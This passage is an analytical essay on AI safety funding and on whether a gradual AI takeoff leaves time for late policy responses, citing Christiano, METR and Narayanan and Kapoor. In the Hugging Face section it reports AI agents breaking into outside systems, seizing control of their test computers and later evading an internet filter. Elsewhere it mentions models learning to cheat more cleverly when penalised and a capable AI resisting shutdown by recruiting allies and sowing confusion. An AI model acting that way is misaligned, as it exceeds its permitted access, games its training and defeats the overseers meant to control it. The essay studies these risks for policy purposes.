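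Nobody knows whether new donations will replace money spent early. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, PierreChuzeville (2026) models the steps required for new money to reach the field. Donors have to be able to sell their shares, decide how fast to give and then choose AI safety over other causes. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders' promise covers charity in general, and charities working on other causes, including global health and animal welfare, also hope to receive the money. An earlier version of *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), from July, reported that the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from new funders.

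The fortune could also shrink. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), some prospective investors valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October and at as little as $1.1 trillion a month later. The company closed its first day of trading at about $1.3 trillion, counting only shares already issued. Unlike FTX, Anthropic sells a real product to millions of customers, so a fall in its shares would probably reduce the fortune without wiping it out.

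A charity director said in an Associated Press report carried by KSL that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Manifund's figures only partly support this. Coefficient Giving's share of the listed total falls from about 72 per cent in 2025 to 54 per cent in 2026, so most of the field would still be in trouble if it stopped giving.

New money may also be unable to replace money spent early. METR cannot accept money from the OpenAI Foundation, according to *We need unhobbled donors*, yet the Foundation is likely to be the second-largest funder on the list. Coefficient Giving gives away its stakes in AI companies to protect the independence of its policy grants. A donor with no ties to the industry who spends everything by 2028 could therefore leave a gap that much richer donors can't fill. One remedy is to promise money early but pay it over many years,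 so that an evaluator can hire now and still afford its staff in 2035.

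## Whether the premise holds if AI advances gradually

An evaluator with funding until 2035 is useful only if people still have time to act on what it finds. That time depends on the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Takeoff is fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years. In the model of the two mistakes, takeoff speed largely determines r, the chance that a late pivot still works.

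If takeoff lasts a weekend, almost nothing people start afterwards can help, and Yudkowsky's argument about a single attempt fully applies. But many researchers expect takeoff to last years, which might give someone who pivots late time to correct the mistake. The asymmetry premise would then lose much of its support.

### What counts as slow

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reports that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) defined a slow takeoff by economic growth instead, as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

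The world economy has grown by about 3 per cent a year in recent decades, which doubles it in about 23 years. Even a takeoff that Christiano would call slow would include a doubling in four years. That takes growth of 19 per cent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

Christiano thought a slow takeoff likely because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He argued that someone would therefore build a slightly worse AGI first, and that it would already transform the economy and give its owner almost as large a military advantage as AGI would. He expected years to pass between AI that could raise economic growth to about 50 per cent a year and AI that could raise it to 100 per cent. On this view, a slow takeoff brings large effects sooner, because they begin before the most capable systems exist. The time when a pivot would do the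 most good may come sooner too.

Continuous progress can also be fast. Discussing a model by Tom Davidson in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual at every point but which nobody would want to ski down. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. He estimated that this would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. That progress would be continuous, but it would be over before a law as slow as the EU's AI Act could go from proposal to full effect.

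*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that steady AI progress may not show in economic statistics until late. Suppose AI produces a thousandth of world output, and its output grows tenfold every year while the rest grows by 3 per cent. Total output then grows by 4 per cent in the first year, 12 per cent in the second and 80 per cent in the third, although AI's growth rate never changes. A government that waited for the figures to confirm the trend would have about a year to respond.

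People could also lose control of events while the economy still looked ordinary, for example if an AI escaped from its developer or the industry became too powerful to regulate. So for a late pivot, Christiano's test is less useful than comparing how long the pivot takes with how long people have between a sign they would act on and the last useful moment.

### Why a late pivot might still work

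Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton make the fullest case that people would have enough time to act. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the speed of AI research is a poor guide to how fast AI changes the world. Developers may release a better model every few months, but hospitals, banks and factories can use it only as fast as people reorganise their work. Narayanan also expects a clear warning sign before it is too late.

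Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners had electric motors for decades before productivity rose much, because they first had to redesign their factories around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. One widely sold tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests, but missed two-thirds of cases when independent researchers checked it at a hospital.

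If harm depends on adoption, slow adoption leaves time to correct mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody will put an AI in charge of something important until it has worked reliably on something less important, so a system that carried out its instructions destructively would usually fail at the less important task first. They want governments to build resilience, the ability to absorb an accident and recover from it, through measures such as incident reporting and better defences against hacking. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few trusted developers because they think this would concentrate power and make society more fragile. Their view is close to the reverse of the asymmetry premise, since they think society can recover from acting late but a drastic early move may do lasting damage.

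Sebastian Mallaby, a biographer of DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, partly agrees. In Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, he says that frontier AI is accelerating very fast but that companies will take a while to make it productive. He points to driverless taxis, which people expected to see everywhere many years ago.

Gradual progress would also make tests on weak systems more informative. Yudkowsky's lender learns little from a ten-dollar loan about whether to lend a billion. But a lender who doubled the loan each time would take 27 doublings to reach a billion, and each loan would be a fairly good guide to the next. A patient thief could still repay every loan but the last and disappear with that one. But that only works if every borrower is patient, and AI models so far have often cheated for very small rewards.

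AI may also supply much of the labour needed for a late shift to safety work. A mathematician takes months to become useful at testing models, but a developer can move AI agents from one research project to another in an afternoon. If AI does most of the research by the time the danger is clear, a company could expand its safety work far faster than a foundation can by hiring people.

Using AI for research reduces the risk only if it speeds up safety research more than capabilities research. Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away at the old pace and the necessary safety research also takes ten years. If AI doubles the speed of both, the safety research still finishes just as dangerous AI arrives, after five years. If AI doubles the speed of capabilities research but makes safety research only 30 per cent faster, dangerous AI arrives after five years and the safety research takes almost eight.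 Wei Dai expects AI to speed up coding much more than philosophy, which is a reason to fear this kind of gap.

### Christiano's warning

Christiano, who defined slow takeoff this way, now wants developers to slow down immediately. He helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, later ran safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, although he speaks only for himself. He began the first of his Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November by claiming that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. 80,000 Hours published the lecture in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. He thought the chance would be something like a coin flip if developers built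 AI as quickly and easily as they could.

Paul Christiano said any estimate of the chance of a catastrophic loss of control is a subjective opinion, and his own estimates have changed quickly. In September he put the chance at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In November he told Dwarkesh Patel in the podcast episode *Paul Christiano* (2026) that the risk over the next year looked more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent. He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down.

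The recent pace of progress had changed his mind. On a benchmark of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours, AI systems now complete about 40 per cent acceptably, up from fewer than 2 per cent a year earlier. He also said that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than in the previous decade. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he calls this an "extremely alarming warning shot" and asks what would happen if machine learning research went the same way. This warning shot is unusual because it hurt nobody, and most people who don't follow mathematics probably missed it.

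Christiano's argument does not depend on a sudden jump in capabilities. He thinks even a continuous acceleration could outpace people's ability to stop it. He told Patel that slowing down partway through would be costly and painful, in part because developers can't protect their systems well enough. If a company built something dangerous and held it back, someone could steal it. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* explains that the company would then be in a close race with a less careful rival and couldn't stop without falling behind. Christiano also doubts that developers and governments would notice problems in time.

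He also does not think a government could simply switch off a capable AI, because the AI could resist by recruiting human allies and spreading confusion. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes his example of a person in the street who can't tell whether a crisis was caused by AI, a government abusing AI or a technology company abusing AI. Such confusion would make it hard to carry out a late pivot that depends on public support.

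Christiano wants developers to slow down now, until security, governance and risk management are good enough for them to stop later. Carl Shulman would save a pause for the period when AI automates AI research. Christiano thinks that period may be beginning, and that a pause saved for it may be unusable unless people prepare first. Shulman also wanted governments to build the ability to act before they need it, so the two disagree less than their views on timing suggest.

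The lectures also weaken the hope that gradual progress will expose misbehaviour while it still does little harm. Christiano says that when developers penalise a model for cheating, it sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. In Yudkowsky's lender analogy, this would be like early defaults teaching later borrowers to wait before defaulting.

His forecast should be treated with caution, partly because his estimate for the next year more than doubled in about two months, which could mean that he overreacted to recent news. Gizmodo, which Infobae cites, noted that urgency helps AI safety organisations raise money, though it thought it would be cynical to consider only that. Narayanan and Kapoor could also argue that completing a freelance task in a test is different from replacing a freelancer.

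But the argument about adoption is weakest for AI research itself. An AI company can use a model to build better ones even before selling it, and without having to persuade a hospital or a bank to change anything.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is advancing gradually is METR's finding, published on 5 November 2026, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

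METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It was much less certain of its estimate that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. Staff told METR that AI was mainly assisting researchers and not yet replacing them.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's main reservations are that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could be too low if AI soon takes over more of the research. In informal polls, employees reported that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's speed is not the same as the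 company's.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said revealing the exact causes could give other developers a road map, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

A doubling of the pace over a year is compatible with a slow takeoff, because it is an acceleration rather than a jump. How much progress follows depends on whether the acceleration continues. If the pace stayed at twice the old rate, the next three years would bring six years' worth of progress. If it doubled again each year, they would bring 14 years' worth. Christiano puts the chance of sustained acceleration at about two in three, up from one in two in September. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident, and its understanding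 of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the review.

Some close observers had not expected this acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that METR's own team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz himself was unsurprised, because employees at the companies had been saying much the same. But someone who looks only at released models can still argue that progress has hardly sped up since 2025, apart from a step at Mythos, because the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

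Outside measures had not settled the matter. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, rather than to AI doing research. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. The change began around October 2025, and the first detailed independent account appeared about 13 months later, which was possible because Anthropic had chosen to invite METR in. Anyone waiting for public evidence before pivoting would have been about a year behind the company.

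### After the Hugging Face breach

Yudkowsky and Soares doubted that alarming incidents would move people much. The response to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test of that view. The times in the table are counted from the end of the attack on 13 July.

| Response | Time after the attack |
|---|---|
| OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible | 1 week |
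| OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training | 5 weeks |
| METR publishes an independent investigation | 6 weeks |
| The White House and six companies sign a voluntary accord | 11 weeks |
| Deadline for the companies to hire outside auditors | 24 weeks |
| Congress passes a law | Not by early December |

The first date comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, and METR dates its investigation to 26 August. The companies responded within weeks, which is fast for large organisations. Governments took longer and made promises that nobody can enforce. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Google DeepMind also supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it, as Trump did.

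The early response also failed to fix the problem. Another OpenAI agent got past an internet filter ten weeks after the attack, when OpenAI had already paused and restarted training.

Christiano thinks the breach followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover. The agents gained control of the computers that ran their own test but, in his account, lacked the ambition to take over completely and did not see people as obstacles. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he describes the harm from such incidents as "very small-scale" but says far more capable systems might do irreversible harm. He told Patel that humanity could find it hard to recover if something like GPT-10 did the same thing.

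Mowshowitz agrees with him but thinks many people don't. He also describes ways a larger breach could end well. The AI might get its score and abandon the computers it had taken over, or people might notice before the damage was too expensive to undo.

The incident partly supports the case for recoverability. It caused little damage, alarmed people, and changed what companies did. Gradual progress makes incidents of that size more likely to precede a large one. But the response was fast enough only because the agents' goals were so limited. In July, OpenAI went a week without knowing that its own agents were responsible, and the delay did limited harm. If the agents had been trying to copy themselves or disable other systems, a week might have been too long.

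### How far AI moves while a law is being written

Laws take much longer than company decisions. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Governor Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025, 34 months later, after vetoing a stricter bill.

METR measures progress by the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI can complete half the time. Its original estimate was that this length doubles about every seven months. *METR time horizons now 10x year* finds that more recent models have doubled it about every 3.5 months, so a doubling time of four months is a slightly cautious version of the recent trend. Growth over 34 months is then

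2^(34/7) ≈ 29 times, or 2^(34/4) ≈ 360 times

If AI could manage ten-minute tasks when lawmakers first took notice, then by the time the law passed it could manage tasks of almost five hours at the slower rate, or 60 hours (about a week and a half of full-time work) at the faster rate. Shorter delays matter much less.

| Response | Delay | Growth if tasks double every 7 months | Growth if tasks double every 4 months |
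|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord after the Hugging Face breach | 2.5 months | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| Biden's executive order after ChatGPT | 11 months | 3 times | 7 times |
| SB 53 after the veto of SB 1047 | 12 months | 3 times | 8 times |
| SB 53 after ChatGPT | 34 months | 29 times | 360 times |

The true rate in this period was probably between the two. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) points out that in the year when California went from rejecting AI regulation to passing it, the longest task AI could complete in METR's tests rose from 41 minutes to 2 hours 53 minutes, doubling about every six months. It also warns that most ChatGPT users no longer notice improvements, because the chatbot already answers their questions well enough. The advances show up mostly in coding tools that politicians and journalists rarely use.

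The calculation is rough. METR's tasks are mainly coding tasks, and an AI that can work for longer is not necessarily proportionally more dangerous. ChatGPT was also not the specific danger SB 53 addresses. Some laws don't go out of date the way training thresholds can. For example, a duty to report serious incidents applies just as well to a model that can work for 60 hours as to one that can work for ten minutes.

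If the length of tasks AI can do doubles at a steady rate, we can estimate how early a warning has to come. If a response takes time L and task length doubles every D, people have to start before AI reaches 1/2^(L/D) of the dangerous task length. Suppose the danger begins when AI can do tasks that take a person a year, or about 2,000 hours. If task length doubles every four months, work on a law that takes 34 months has to start by the time AI can do tasks of about five and a half hours. Work on a law that takes 12 months can start at 250 hours, and work on an emergency order that takes two months can start at about 1,400.

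Cutting the delay from 34 months to 12 therefore helps more than almost any plausible improvement in forecasting. Officials can shorten the delay by drafting rules, training inspectors and giving an agency the legal power to act in advance. The federal government restricted models within a month or two after Mythos because it already had export controls to use. This preparation is itself an early move, but one of the least harmful, and changing course late may depend on it.

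### Losses with no last moment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that might never produce a warning shot. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do this work better and more cheaply, competition will push organisations to replace people, and those organisations will then have less reason to care what people want.

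Losing influence in one area makes it harder for people to keep it in another. A company that no longer needs staff could use its profits to lobby for rules that suit it, and a government that relied on taxing that company might agree. This could happen without any hostile AI, and each decision to replace people might look sensible to whoever makes it. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose influence over the future this way, which they count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives.

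OpenAI staff forced Altman's return in 2023 and Brockman's retreat in 2026 because the company couldn't do without them. People could lose this leverage if AI agents could do their jobs. The same protest might then achieve nothing, and nobody would be able to tell exactly when it had stopped working.

A slow takeoff makes this problem worse in some ways, because organisations have years to adapt to AI without a shock that makes anyone reconsider. But it also gives voters years to notice and respond. People who do not work, such as pensioners, often have a lot of political influence because they vote and own property. Governments that live on oil revenue have a mixed record. Many of them allow their citizens little say, perhaps because they don't depend on their taxes, but Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one. If that example is a guide, the outcome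 depends on whether people secure their rights before governments stop needing their work, so this problem is poorly suited to a late pivot even if the decline takes decades.

Released model weights are a simpler case, since gradual progress doesn't make them any easier to recall. It may even make acting too late more likely. If each new open model is only slightly more capable than the last, no single release stands out as the one to prevent, and a later rule can stop only future releases.

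Suppose the best freely available models are a year behind the best private ones. When a private model first becomes dangerous, a government has about a year to prevent the free release of an equally dangerous one. A law that takes 34 months would be almost two years late. The government may have even less time if the private model's weights are stolen, since a thief doesn't have to build anything. Society can still reduce the harm afterwards, for instance by repairing the software flaws that a hacking model exploits. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of resilience, but it only helps where a defence is possible, and it doesn't restore the option of keeping the model private.

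### Which late pivots a slow takeoff saves

In a slow takeoff, it is possible to recover from acting too late if the response takes only weeks or months and the people who have to make it can see the warning signs. Moving researchers to safety work is the clearest case, especially if AI does much of that work. A developer can also tighten its safeguards, hold back a model or stop a training run quickly, as OpenAI did in August. A government with the necessary legal powers can impose emergency restrictions within weeks or months. These measures would help little if the takeoff lasted only a couple of days.

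A late start on laws and treaties is harder to recover from, because they may take as long as the takeoff. Even a four-year takeoff leaves little room for a law that takes 34 months if lawmakers wait until the danger is clear, and an international agreement could take longer. Preparation can make some of these measures possible in time. A government that already has a draft treaty, a way to track chips and AI companies with good security may be able to put a pause in place within months, which is why Christiano wants that work done first.

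Suppose X is still 300 and c is still 5 in the earlier model. If a late move of researchers works nine times in ten (r = 0.9) and an early one does no lasting harm (q = 0), the foundation should move them once it thinks there is a 14 per cent chance that dangerous AI comes soon. If a late campaign for a law works only one time in ten (r = 0.1) and an early one has a one in ten chance of ruining it (q = 0.1), the threshold is 11 per cent. These numbers are hypothetical, and the two thresholds are close, but a foundation that moves its researchers at the wrong time can usually recover, while campaigners who get the timing of a law wrong may fail whether they were early or late.

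A slow takeoff doesn't help recover model weights that people have already downloaded or stolen, or influence that people have lost by the time they notice, so acting too late can be irreversible in those cases.
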